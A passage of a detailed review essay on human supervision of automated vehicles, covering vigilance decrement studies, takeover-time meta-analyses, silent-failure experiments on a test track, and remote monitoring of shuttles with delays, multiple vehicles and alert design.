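where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the attendant would be to see this scene if the danger were real. If p drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the attendant needs about a hundred times stronger evidence to justify the same stop. An attendant who regards a miss as vastly worse than a jolt may still stop early. Otherwise the easiest way to get stronger evidence is to wait and see whether the shuttle brakes, and in the tail-lift example the attendant had 2.8 seconds for everything.

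### Supervising a simulated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for roadside hazards. The participants' detection rate fell steeply and their responses slowed as the drive went on. They also rated the task as demanding and distressing.

The same researchers published a follow-up in 2019 with 60 licensed drivers, mostly students about 20 years old, who took part for course credit. The simulated car kept its lane at 60 mph on a straight, foggy road. Other cars stood at the junctions, and about one in 19 stuck out 38 cm into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect the cars that stuck out, so the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel when one appeared. Each standing car was visible for a third of a second. The researchers varied whether the cars appeared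 every two or every four seconds, and whether the driver could predict which side of the road the next one would be on.

Rice University reported that drivers' accuracy dropped by between 7 and 21 percent over the drive, and that even in the first ten minutes they detected at best close to 88 percent of hazards. Most of the decline came between the first ten minutes and the second. Drivers did worse when cars came more often and when they couldn't predict which side to watch.

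Szalma and colleagues argued in 2014 that the vigilance decrement is partly caused by artificial displays, because they found no decline when people moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene. The two driving experiments also used a moving scene but did find a decline, so movement and realism alone do not prevent the decline. However, the foggy road was a very plain scene.

Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, made the hazard much easier to see. Their 117 participants, with an average age of 20.5, watched a 45-minute driving video on a monitor and pressed the space bar when an oncoming car crossed the centre line. A car passed every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 cars crossed the line. Participants had five seconds to respond. Between the first and last quarters of the hazards, the share they caught fell from 98.7 to 93.8 percent and their average response time rose from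 1.03 to 1.11 seconds.

The slowing hardly matters for a shuttle, because 0.08 seconds is a small part of the 2.8 seconds available. The rise in misses from 1.3 to 6.2 percent matters more. Even so, these participants missed fewer hazards at the end than the 2019 drivers did at the start, which suggests that how visible a failure is can matter more than how long someone has been watching.

*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes an experiment in which 48 people drove through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking. The system missed obstacles for some drivers, worked perfectly for others, and gave false alarms for the rest. Drivers were more vigilant with the less sensitive systems and performed better when a potentially fatal failure occurred. More automation led to significantly worse driver performance, regardless of the braking system's bias. The paper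 calls these vehicles Level 3, but the drivers had to monitor the system for failures, as drivers must at Level 2.

The result supports Koopman and Osyk's claim that supervisors get worse as failures become rarer. But engineers should not necessarily leave errors in to keep supervisors watchful, because the extra errors can do more harm than the extra watchfulness prevents.

Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues also studied vigilance on real roads. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, people drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both manually and with partial automation, while the researchers measured their response times to a detection task over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined more over time with the automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and the researchers attribute the differences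 between the cars to the design of the in-car interfaces. The study makes it less likely that the decline is a laboratory artefact, but slower responses to a detection task are not a measure of how many automation failures the same drivers would have missed.

### Worn out or bored

Researchers disagree about why people get worse at watching. The overload view is that watching is hard mental work that uses up attention faster than people can restore it. The underload view is that the task gives people too little to do, so they become drowsy or start thinking about something else. Which view is right affects whether an attendant should be given less to do or more.

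Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people slide into "mindlessness". In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this idea by measuring workload and stress in two types of vigilance task, and attributed the decrement to overload instead. The reasoning is that people whose minds have wandered should not find the task demanding. But forcing oneself to keep looking at a dull scene can feel like hard work, so high ratings of effort do not rule out boredom.

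The 2019 driving experiment partly supports the overload explanation. Detection was worse in more demanding conditions, and sensitivity fell over the drive, which researchers often interpret as a sign of depleted attention. Depletion should make sensitivity fall faster in the demanding conditions. On average it did, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because each condition had only 15 people.

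Adding a second task should help show whether the vigilance decrement comes from overload or underload, because it should hurt the performance of overloaded people and improve that of underloaded people. Mishler and Chen review earlier experiments that found both effects. Truck drivers in a simulator drove better with a short voice task every 15 minutes, and people monitoring air traffic avoided the decrement when they had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. In other experiments, people who had to hold words or positions in memory while they watched declined more than people who only watched. The helpful tasks were mostly brief and occasional, while the harmful ones tended to be continuous and to load memory.

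In their own experiment, Mishler and Chen gave two of the three groups eight spoken yes-or-no questions, spread at random through the drive. One group answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The other answered questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 mph. Overload theory predicted that the group without questions would do best, the general-knowledge group second, and the road group worst. Underload theory predicted the opposite order.

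Neither prediction came true. The general-knowledge group caught 98.0 percent of the hazards, and the other two groups each caught 94.5 percent. Mishler and Chen conclude that depletion and disengagement both contribute. They think any question re-engages the driver, but that the road questions also occupied the driver's eyes, which cancelled the benefit. They add that sensitivity fell during the drive, which fits depletion, and that the criterion rose, which fits disengagement.

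The result is good evidence against a pure overload theory, since an extra task more than halved the misses. It is weaker evidence for depletion, because nobody predicted that the benefit and the cost of the road questions would cancel exactly, and the questions may have drawn attention to the wrong side of the road. They were all about objects on the right-hand side, while the hazards came from the oncoming lane. False alarms were also so rare, at about 3 percent, that the estimates of sensitivity and criterion are uncertain, as Mishler and Chen acknowledge.

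The two theories may be compatible. Thomson and colleagues have argued that mind-wandering uses the same limited attention that the task needs. An attendant could also be overloaded at a busy junction and bored two minutes later on an empty access road.

### Time on task, rarity and trust

It is common to say that supervisors "lose vigilance" without saying which of three things has happened to them.

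| Effect | What causes it | When it appears | Does a break remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Watching without interruption | Mostly within the first 35 minutes | Probably, at least in part |
| Rarity | Few of the situations a person sees are dangerous | Once the person has learned how rare danger is | No |
| Trust | The automation has worked steadily so far | After about 20 minutes in the laboratory; in service it may go on building for months | Probably not |

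A new attendant on a very reliable shuttle may check everything in the first week, because trust takes time to develop. An experienced attendant just back from lunch is rested but still expects nothing to go wrong. If a software update removes most of the shuttle's errors, failures become rarer immediately, while attendants' expectations adjust over the following weeks.

The experiments rarely separate the effects of time and rarity cleanly. In the 2019 driving study, 10 percent of the cars were dangerous in the practice drive and about 5 percent in the main drive. Mishler and Chen showed three hazards a minute in practice and 1.7 a minute afterwards. Participants may have expected more hazards than they got and gradually adjusted, in which case some of the apparent effect of time would be an effect of rarity. The National Academies review also reports that the vigilance decrement often reflects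 a more cautious criterion, with a real loss of sensitivity mainly in very demanding tasks. This adjustment cannot be the whole explanation, because sensitivity fell in both driving studies, and because the general-knowledge group in the later one had the same practice as the others but became less cautious than they did.

The emergency-braking experiment cannot separate the effect of rarity from the effect of trust. A system that misses more obstacles gives its driver more failures to handle and more reason to distrust it, and either could have made the drivers watchful. The road-clip experiments isolate the effect of rarity better because they involved no automation that people could come to trust, and the same people saw hazards at both rates.

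### Which way the limits push the results

The largest gap between these experiments and a real service is how often there is something to catch.

| Setting | Events to catch per hour |
|---|---|
| Mackworth's Clock Test | 24 |
| Molloy and Parasuraman | 2 (one in a 30-minute session) |
| Driving simulator, 2019 | 48 or 96 |
| Mishler and Chen | 91 |
| Shuttle with one dangerous failure per 1,000 km, at 13 km/h | 0.013 (one in 77 hours) |

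Students in the space-bar experiment had something to catch about 7,000 times as often as the attendant on that shuttle. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the laboratory figures probably understate the share of failures that supervisors miss in service. The experiments did not test such low rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Short sessions also make the figures too optimistic, mainly because they leave out the tiredness of a full shift and the trust that builds up over months. They miss less of the vigilance decrement, most of which occurs within half an hour. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested people over three sessions and Parasuraman and colleagues over four, which is far less experience than an attendant has. However, a shuttle stops regularly to let people on and off, and if these pauses work as short breaks, uninterrupted simulator drives overstate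 the decline within a shift.

The figures are probably too pessimistic because they come from student volunteers, who have little training and nothing at stake. An attendant knows the route and could see somebody get hurt if they miss a failure. But the figures may be only slightly too pessimistic, since the wartime radar observers and the radiologists were skilled and motivated and still missed what they were looking for. Most participants in the driving experiments were also about 20, and older attendants may respond more slowly.

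Showing a signal for only a third of a second also exaggerates how often people would miss a real failure. A shuttle's failure to slow down lasts a second or more, and according to the National Academies review, people detect signals better the longer they last, up to about four seconds. The steady stream of cars in the simulators, up to 30 a minute, made watching harder than it would be on a quiet street.

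The task was also easier than real supervision in other ways. The participants in the driving simulators knew what kind of hazard to look for, whereas an attendant has to recognise failures that nobody has described. They also only had to press a key or a button, with no risk that a needless press would throw a passenger to the floor.

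## Experiments on taking over in time

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to act before the time budget runs out. Researchers have measured how long this takes in well over a hundred takeover experiments, nearly all in car simulators.

### How a takeover experiment works

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a typical experiment. Fifty-seven drivers each sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of three screens while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. As a side task, they watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when it returned to where it had been a set number of moves earlier. After 30 to 60 seconds, three beeps and a message told them to take over, 7 seconds before the car would have reached a crash blocking the lane. They had to change lanes, pass the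 crash and hand control back. Each driver did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and harder or easier versions of the side task.

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10 percent. The Delft team also measured the quality of the response by how close the car came to a collision, how hard it braked and how sharply the driver steered. Afterwards the drivers rated the risk, their own performance and whether they had enough time.

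Other experiments omit the takeover request. The automation drifts out of its lane or fails to react to an obstacle, and timing starts when the problem becomes visible. This design is much closer to a silent failure but much less common.

Researchers usually define the time budget as the time left until the collision. With a 7-second budget, a driver who wants to stop has only about 5 seconds to start braking, because a car braking hard from 100 km/h has to start about 2 seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle.

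### What lengthens and shortens takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a newer review of 100 articles, repeats these figures instead of pooling the data again. It describes them as 520 takeover cases, but each figure is an average, so individual drivers must have varied more than the range suggests.

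Much of the range in average takeover times comes from differences in what the experimenters asked people to do. The longest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. To find out what affects takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, where everything else stayed the same.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
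| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | More than five |
| Holding a device during the side task | +1.33 s | More than five |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual side task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s | More than five |
| Takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
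| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | More than five |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | More than five |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual signal | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

The effect of the time budget shows that drivers partly choose how quickly they take over. Those with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. A driver who took 3 seconds with a budget of 7 might have managed 2 with a budget of 4. This ability to speed up probably helps less in a silent failure, because a supervisor who has not noticed the failure has no reason to hurry.

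People holding a device take over more slowly mainly because they have to put it away and move their arms, which can take longer than understanding the signal. This matters for attendants who carry a controller or help passengers with luggage.

The effects can also combine. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. It predicts 2.15 seconds for an urgent situation with an audible request and a hands-free visual task. Holding a device raises this to 2.71 seconds, and also having to account for other road users raises it to about 3.25 seconds. If the request is silent as well, the prediction is about 4 seconds, nearly twice the first.

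Age had no clear effect on how quickly people took over. Older people have slower reactions on simple tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to. The experiments give little reason to assume that an older attendant would be slower to take over, although few participants were in their eighties.

The effect of practice is the most troubling one for rare failures. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, usually with several takeovers. The Delft drivers knew that a request would come within a minute, and by the ninth request they also knew how to respond. An attendant's first dangerous failure in months is more like the first takeover in an experiment, or worse, so the pooled average probably underestimates how long the attendant would take. Safety drivers in road tests averaged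 even less, about 1.1 seconds, but they were also expecting trouble.

The pooled results also contain very little about silent failures, since only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request. The averages leave out drivers who never reacted, because they have no takeover time. The table's difference of 0.58 seconds can therefore understate how much the lack of a request hinders drivers.

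### Why the average misleads

A supervisor fails when one takeover takes too long, however quick the others were. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, which an average hides.

Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form an ordinary bell curve. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithms) be 0.5. Then

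mean = 2.5 × e^(0.5² / 2) ≈ 2.8 seconds

share above 5 seconds = P(Z > ln(5 / 2.5) / 0.5) = P(Z > 1.39) ≈ 8 percent

where Z is a standard normal variable. An operator who compares the mean of 2.8 seconds with a time budget of 5 seconds sees more than 2 seconds to spare, yet one takeover in twelve comes too late. To cover 99 percent of takeovers, the budget would have to be about 8 seconds.

The spread in this invented example is realistic. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was about 12.3 percent higher than the median. In a log-normal distribution, that gap corresponds to a spread of 0.48. However, they tested the log-normal shape on study averages rather than individual takeovers, so the exact share in the tail remains uncertain.

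Two groups with the same mean takeover time can differ greatly in safety. If the mean is 2.8 seconds, about 2 percent of takeovers exceed 5 seconds when the spread is 0.3, and about 13 percent do when it is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer averages also tended to vary more, so the average gives some information about the slowest takeovers. But they warn against using their results to estimate crash likelihood or set a safe time budget, because an extreme case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, may cause a crash.

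The average looks even better when it leaves out people who never respond. If 5 in 100 supervisors never react and the other 95 follow the distribution above, the reported mean is still 2.8 seconds, but about 13 in 100 now miss the 5-second limit.

### From the first input to a finished correction

When the driver first turns the wheel or presses the brake, the car is still heading for the obstacle. Liang and colleagues call the time between this first input and the end of the time budget the "takeover buffer". In their review, they calculated it by subtracting average takeover times from the time budgets that researchers had recommended. The takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the buffer was 6 seconds. If the recommended budgets are about right, most of the time a driver needs comes after the first input, where the usual measurement stops.

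In the Delft experiment, safety and comfort were best with a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds, but this is limited support for a buffer of that size because every driver had the same 7-second budget. Only those who responded within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer that long. They may have done better because they were more skilled or alert, so giving slower drivers a longer buffer might not produce the same result. An experiment that varied the buffer independently of drivers' response times would provide better evidence.

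Drivers can respond quickly but still respond badly. Some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found quick but violent braking or steering when people had little time or a heavy mental load. In the Delft simulator, denser traffic brought drivers closer to a collision and made them brake harder and steer more sharply. A harder side task also brought them closer to a collision but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered, so measuring only braking and steering would have missed its effect.

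The speed and quality of a takeover may depend on different things. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed what appears to be the same 57-driver experiment. Drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner. Spare capacity, the gap between what a driver can do and what the situation demands, was more closely related to the quality of the takeover. An attendant who understands the scene might therefore press a button promptly but choose the wrong one if too much is happening at once.

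The team excluded 16 of the 513 takeovers because the driver had taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that switched modes. This is sensible for measuring takeover time, but forgetting to switch modes could also prevent a shuttle attendant from taking manual control when it is needed.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues report in *Automation Aftereffects* that, in simulator studies, people drove less well, responded later and swerved harder after a period of automated driving. Longer periods seem to make this worse. It is less certain how far these findings hold on real roads.

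### When nothing announces the failure

The best evidence on silent failures comes from a test track near Gothenburg. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 Volvo employees supervise a car that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. None of them worked on automated driving. The automation drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either a stationary inflatable car or a full garbage bag about 3 seconds ahead.

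| Experiment | Participants | Instructions and reminders | What happened at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instructions to supervise; no reminders | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered, only 1 of them before the car braked |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual; warnings for looking away | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 3 | 60 | Training with videos; warnings for looking away, and for half the drivers also for taking their hands off the wheel | 16 hit the obstacle |

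In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders in the two later experiments mostly prevented this, and drivers had their eyes on the road when they needed to respond. Yet 21 of those 76 drivers, or 28 percent, drove into the obstacle. With so few drivers, the true share could plausibly be from 19 to 39 percent.

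The training told drivers that the car did not detect objects on the road and showed them what to do about it. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not visibly help either. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel during the last 15 seconds, so having hands on the wheel did not guarantee a response. The groups were too small to rule out a benefit of up to about 15 percentage points from the requirement.

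Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. Those who crashed had seen the obstacle but believed the car would deal with it. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Half an hour of smooth driving had apparently influenced their expectations more than the training had.

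A later analysis of the videos supports this explanation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, timed when each of the 76 drivers first looked surprised, put their hands on the wheel, steered and braked. The obstacle was briefly visible about 11 seconds before the drivers reached it, until the leading car hid it. Drivers who later reported high trust in the car and those who reported low trust looked surprised at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. The high-trust drivers then steered a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching it, and the low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before.

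Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 low-trust drivers did. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

These figures suggest that drivers often took too long to decide to act, even after noticing something odd. Pipkorn and colleagues propose that drivers who expect the automation to brake wait longer to respond as an obstacle grows larger in view. They cite a study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which a car in front braked and adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe distance, failed without warning. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who knew that braking was their job.

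Expectation may not fully explain the crashes, though. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have changed their answers. In an analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. They may have been less prepared in ways that their gaze during the last few seconds did not reveal. A few also said that hitting the object probably would not have been dangerous in a controlled test, which is plausible because it was a garbage bag.

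None of the groups drove manually, so the experiments cannot show how many drivers would have hit the obstacle without automation. The test was hard because a driver travelling at 70 km/h who wanted to stop had to start braking hard within about 1.6 seconds of the leading car revealing the obstacle, although swerving was possible later. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a recent simulator study, compared supervising automation with driving manually. Drivers supervising automation began their first relevant manoeuvre later and with less time left before a collision. Automation therefore probably contributed to the crashes on the test track, but is unlikely to have caused all of them.

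An earlier failure did not reliably prepare drivers for a later one either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. Practice makes people respond faster to a familiar request, but they may learn little from a lane drift about whether the car will stop for an obstacle.

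### What carries over to a shuttle

No published experiment seems to have measured how quickly shuttle attendants take over. The two large reviews are about drivers in cars, and the time-budget experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate mostly simulated speeds of 60 to 130 km/h. Applying their results to shuttles therefore takes some guesswork.

The shuttle's low speed gives its attendant more time to intervene. If a vehicle ahead revealed an obstacle 60 metres away, as on the Gothenburg track, an attendant on a shuttle at 18 km/h would have about 11 seconds to press the stop button. A hard stop from 12 mph takes under 2 seconds, so the 6-second buffer from motorway experiments is far longer than an attendant needs for a plain stop, though driving the shuttle manually might need that long.

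In a silent failure, though, most of those 11 seconds may pass before anything seems wrong. The attendant in the tail-lift example had 2.8 seconds. If takeover times followed the log-normal distribution above, about 41 percent would be longer than that. At 7 mph, the attendant would have had almost 6 seconds, and between 4 and 5 percent of takeover times would be longer.

Those percentages assume that an attendant takes over as quickly as a seated driver with the controls in front of them, but an attendant may be slower. If turning round from the passengers and reaching the button adds one second to every takeover, the share that comes too late with a 5-second budget rises from 8 to about 17 percent. An attendant who is already watching the road with a hand near the button avoids most of this delay, and may be faster than a driver who has to move a foot to the brake.

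The finding about expectation probably applies best to shuttle attendants, because it doesn't depend on pedals or speed. An attendant may have watched the shuttle stop for hundreds of parked cars, far more reassurance than the Volvo employees got in half an hour. But attendants who intervene every day know that the shuttle makes mistakes, and they have real passengers and pedestrians to worry about. They may trust the shuttle the right amount in situations where it often fails, but too much in those where it almost never does.

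At a shuttle's low speed, the drivers who crashed in Gothenburg because they realised a second too late that they had to act might well have stopped in time, but any who stayed convinced until the end that the vehicle would stop by itself would have hit the obstacle at any speed.

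## Experiments with remote monitors

A shuttle operator can move the supervisor from the cabin to a control room. Goodall (2020) points out in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* that with one remote supervisor per vehicle, the operator would save money only by hiring where wages are lower. Operators therefore want each supervisor to look after several vehicles. That supervisor sees the streets only through cameras and has to divide attention among them.

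### What the camera leaves out

A remote monitor cannot feel the vehicle's motion, may not hear a horn or a shout, and cannot turn to see what is coming from the side. The monitor usually gets flat pictures from fixed cameras, and has to know roughly how big vans are to judge the distance to one. A tail-lift seen edge-on gives very few cues to its distance.

The data link delays both the video and any command to stop. It can also fail altogether, as it occasionally did in some of the demonstrations that Goodall reviewed. A monitor may take a moment to notice that the picture has frozen, because video from a shuttle waiting at a stop hardly moves either. A stop command may not get through during a failure, so the shuttle must be able to stop by itself when it loses the link.

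On a weak connection, the operator has to compress the video. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues in which heavy compression significantly slowed people's reactions. With milder compression, people felt they performed worse, although their reaction times did not measurably change. Complaints about the picture may therefore be a useful warning before reactions slow.

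### Delay in metres

During a delay, a vehicle travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. For a remote monitor, the relevant delay is the time the picture takes to arrive plus the time the command takes to travel back.

| Source of delay | Seconds | Shuttle at 18 km/h | Car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video over a 4G network, average in a field test that Goodall cites | 0.18 | 0.9 m | 2.5 m |
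| Picture and command, Munich simulator at its best | 0.41 | 2.1 m | 5.7 m |
| The same simulator with 0.3 s added | 0.7 | 3.5 m | 9.7 m |
| Picture frozen for three seconds (invented) | 3 | 15 m | 42 m |

In 0.7 seconds, the shuttle travels almost as far as the 4 metres it needs to brake. This delay matters little if the monitor sees the problem 60 metres ahead, but a lot in a silent failure. The attendant in the tail-lift example had 2.8 seconds to react, and a remote monitor with a 0.7-second delay would have 2.1. If takeover times followed the log-normal distribution used earlier, the share of takeovers that came too late would rise from 41 to 64 percent. The true share is probably higher, because the distribution is based on people sitting in the car.

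Most experiments on delay have tested remote driving, which is harder than pressing a stop button. In the Munich simulator, Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people, mostly from a university, drive a simulated car in front of three large screens. Each person made five drives past hazards such as a rolling box, roadworks and pedestrians getting off a bus. In four drives, the researchers added 0.1 or 0.3 seconds of delay and cut the video to 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. The fifth had no added delay and much better video.

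Participants corrected their steering more often with the longer delay. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.6 times, so the experiment does not establish whether the longer delay affects crashes. With the better of the two reduced video settings, participants drove within 2 km/h of their best-case speed despite the longer delay. Maintaining speed has a drawback, because a driver who does not slow down travels farther during each delay.

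Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also conclude that heart rate can reveal overload before driving suffers. Their results table, as printed, does not support this. It shows heart rate rising with better video, and the gaps between heartbeats getting longer as the heart beats faster.

Other experiments suggest that people can drive a vehicle slowly despite considerable delay. In a simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues (2019), a delay of 0.15 seconds made no significant difference. A delay of 0.3 seconds clearly worsened driving in difficult tasks such as weaving between pylons, but was often tolerable in simple or slow ones. Goodall cites a closed-track test in which a remote driver kept a real car in its lane at 30 km/h with a constant half-second delay. He warns that results from such controlled, low-risk tests may not carry over to traffic.

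Making a delay constant by lengthening it can help remote drivers but harm remote monitors. Drivers cope better with a constant delay than with a variable one, and Liu and colleagues halved driving errors by replacing a variable delay averaging 0.097 seconds with a constant one of 0.358 seconds. Goodall notes that this change could be disastrous in a sudden emergency. A monitor who can only tell the vehicle to stop gains nothing from a constant delay, and at 18 km/h the vehicle travels another 1.3 metres in the added time.

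### Watching several vehicles

Earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to twelve, partly because researchers had mixed watching with helping. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, tested only watching. Their 24 participants watched three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles on a large screen in four 15-minute trials. When a vehicle seemed stuck, they assigned it to an imaginary colleague. They could not stop or steer the vehicles.

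Participants had the best situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and often handed over vehicles that needed no help.

The results for nine vehicles are less clear. The paper reports that people could handle brief surges to nine without a significant loss of performance, while Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says that performance "dropped considerably". Both could be true, since a large average drop can fall short of statistical significance with 24 people. It would be risky to plan a service that relies on one person monitoring nine vehicles.

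Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, which Coventry University considers close to the time people need to evaluate a situation fully. They probably spent some of that time waiting deliberately, because a stationary vehicle often moves off again by itself. They had also been watching all along, so the figure does not show how long someone joining midway would need. If understanding the situation took 13 seconds, a shuttle at 18 km/h would travel 65 metres in that time, and remote help would come far too late to prevent a collision.

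Every situation that participants had to catch was a stopped vehicle, which stays on the screen until somebody looks at it. None involved a moving vehicle about to hit something, where a silent failure can lead to a collision before anyone looks.

Suppose that a monitor looks at each vehicle's picture for one second in turn, needs two seconds to respond, and has a link with a total delay of 0.4 seconds. In the tail-lift example, this leaves 0.4 of the 2.8 seconds to spare. The monitor has to be looking at the right picture when the first sign appears, or turn to it within 0.4 seconds. The best possible chance of catching the failure is

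(1 + 0.4) / number of vehicles,

or 47 percent with three vehicles, 28 percent with five and 14 percent with ten. Something moving at the edge of the monitor's vision might improve these odds in other cases, but a shuttle that is failing to brake looks just as it did a second earlier. Five vehicles may be the best number for spotting stuck vehicles and still be far too many for preventing collisions.

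The number five also depends on how often the vehicles need attention. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a second paper on the same experiment, reports that about every ten minutes each vehicle made a stop designed to tempt the participant to intervene, so five vehicles produced about 30 such stops an hour. If real shuttles each needed attention once an hour, a monitor would have to supervise 30 of them to be equally busy. Some companies have proposed more than 30 vehicles per person, which Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, consider more commercially desirable than appropriate.

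A monitor with a few reliable shuttles may get bored and intervene unnecessarily, while one with 30 has almost no chance of looking at the right picture in time. The experiment can't show how serious the boredom would become, because each trial lasted only 15 minutes and the vigilance decrement normally takes longer to develop fully. The participants were also experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring. Professional monitors might intervene unnecessarily less often, but over months they could come to trust the vehicles too much.

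### An alert that made people intervene less

Each vehicle's panel on the Coventry display had a forward video, a short text message, a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a coloured border. The border was meant to show how likely the vehicle was to need help. Green meant the vehicle was moving, amber appeared after it had been stationary for ten seconds, and red meant it could not determine whether it could continue.

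To test the amber alert, Bogg and Birrell left it out for one vehicle's last stop in each trial. They expected participants to miss more vehicles that needed help without it, but participants intervened significantly more often, both at tempting stops and when they should have left the vehicle alone. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions, but it also reduced interventions that the vehicles may have needed.

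Bogg and Birrell think people feel a strong urge to act when a vehicle stands still, and that the alert calms them by suggesting that the vehicle understands its situation. The instructions probably helped too, since they defined amber as a stop that was likely to be temporary.

Another possible explanation is that participants took the unchanged border as a sign that something was wrong with the vehicle. Without the alert, the border stayed green even though the vehicle had been standing for much longer than ten seconds. The missing alert also always came at the end of a trial, when people may have been quicker to intervene anyway. An experiment that compared displays with and without an amber stage from the start would separate these explanations.

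The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). Passengers getting on or off accounted for 54 percent of unnecessary interventions. Passengers get on or off a shuttle at every stop, so its monitors would have the same problem all day. Some participants suggested a camera inside the vehicle or updates on boarding, which seems sensible for a shuttle too.

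The text messages influenced participants most. When a vehicle requested help, participants provided it 92 percent of the time, and when it did not, they left it alone 94 percent of the time. This behavior is efficient only if the vehicle detects when it needs help, which Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers the first serious safety concern about remote assistance.

### A vehicle that stops first and then calls

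Engineers can also have a separate onboard program watch for problems and call a person only after the vehicle has reacted. At Clausthal University of Technology, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues built such a monitor, which they call a dependability cage, for driverless parcel vans (*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025).

The cage continually calculates a safe zone around the van from its speed and steering. If the lidar returns more than a set number of points from inside that zone, the cage registers an obstacle. It also checks whether the camera image is sharp enough. If either check fails, it triggers an emergency stop and alerts a remote operator.

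The operator looks at the live video and decides how the van should proceed. If a person playing with a ball has left the road, the operator puts the van back into fully automated driving. If a rubbish bin partly blocks a narrow street, the operator selects a limited mode in which the van may pass closer to objects than usual. The operator then watches continuously and can stop the van at any time. Once the van is through, it sends a request to return to normal driving, which the operator must approve. The operator can also drive the van manually by remote control.

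This arrangement suits a remote supervisor much better than constant watching. The first response happens on board, so it does not depend on the data link or anyone's attention. The operator usually has to understand the scene only after the van has stopped. In the limited mode, however, the operator is a remote monitor again, and the van has less clearance than usual.

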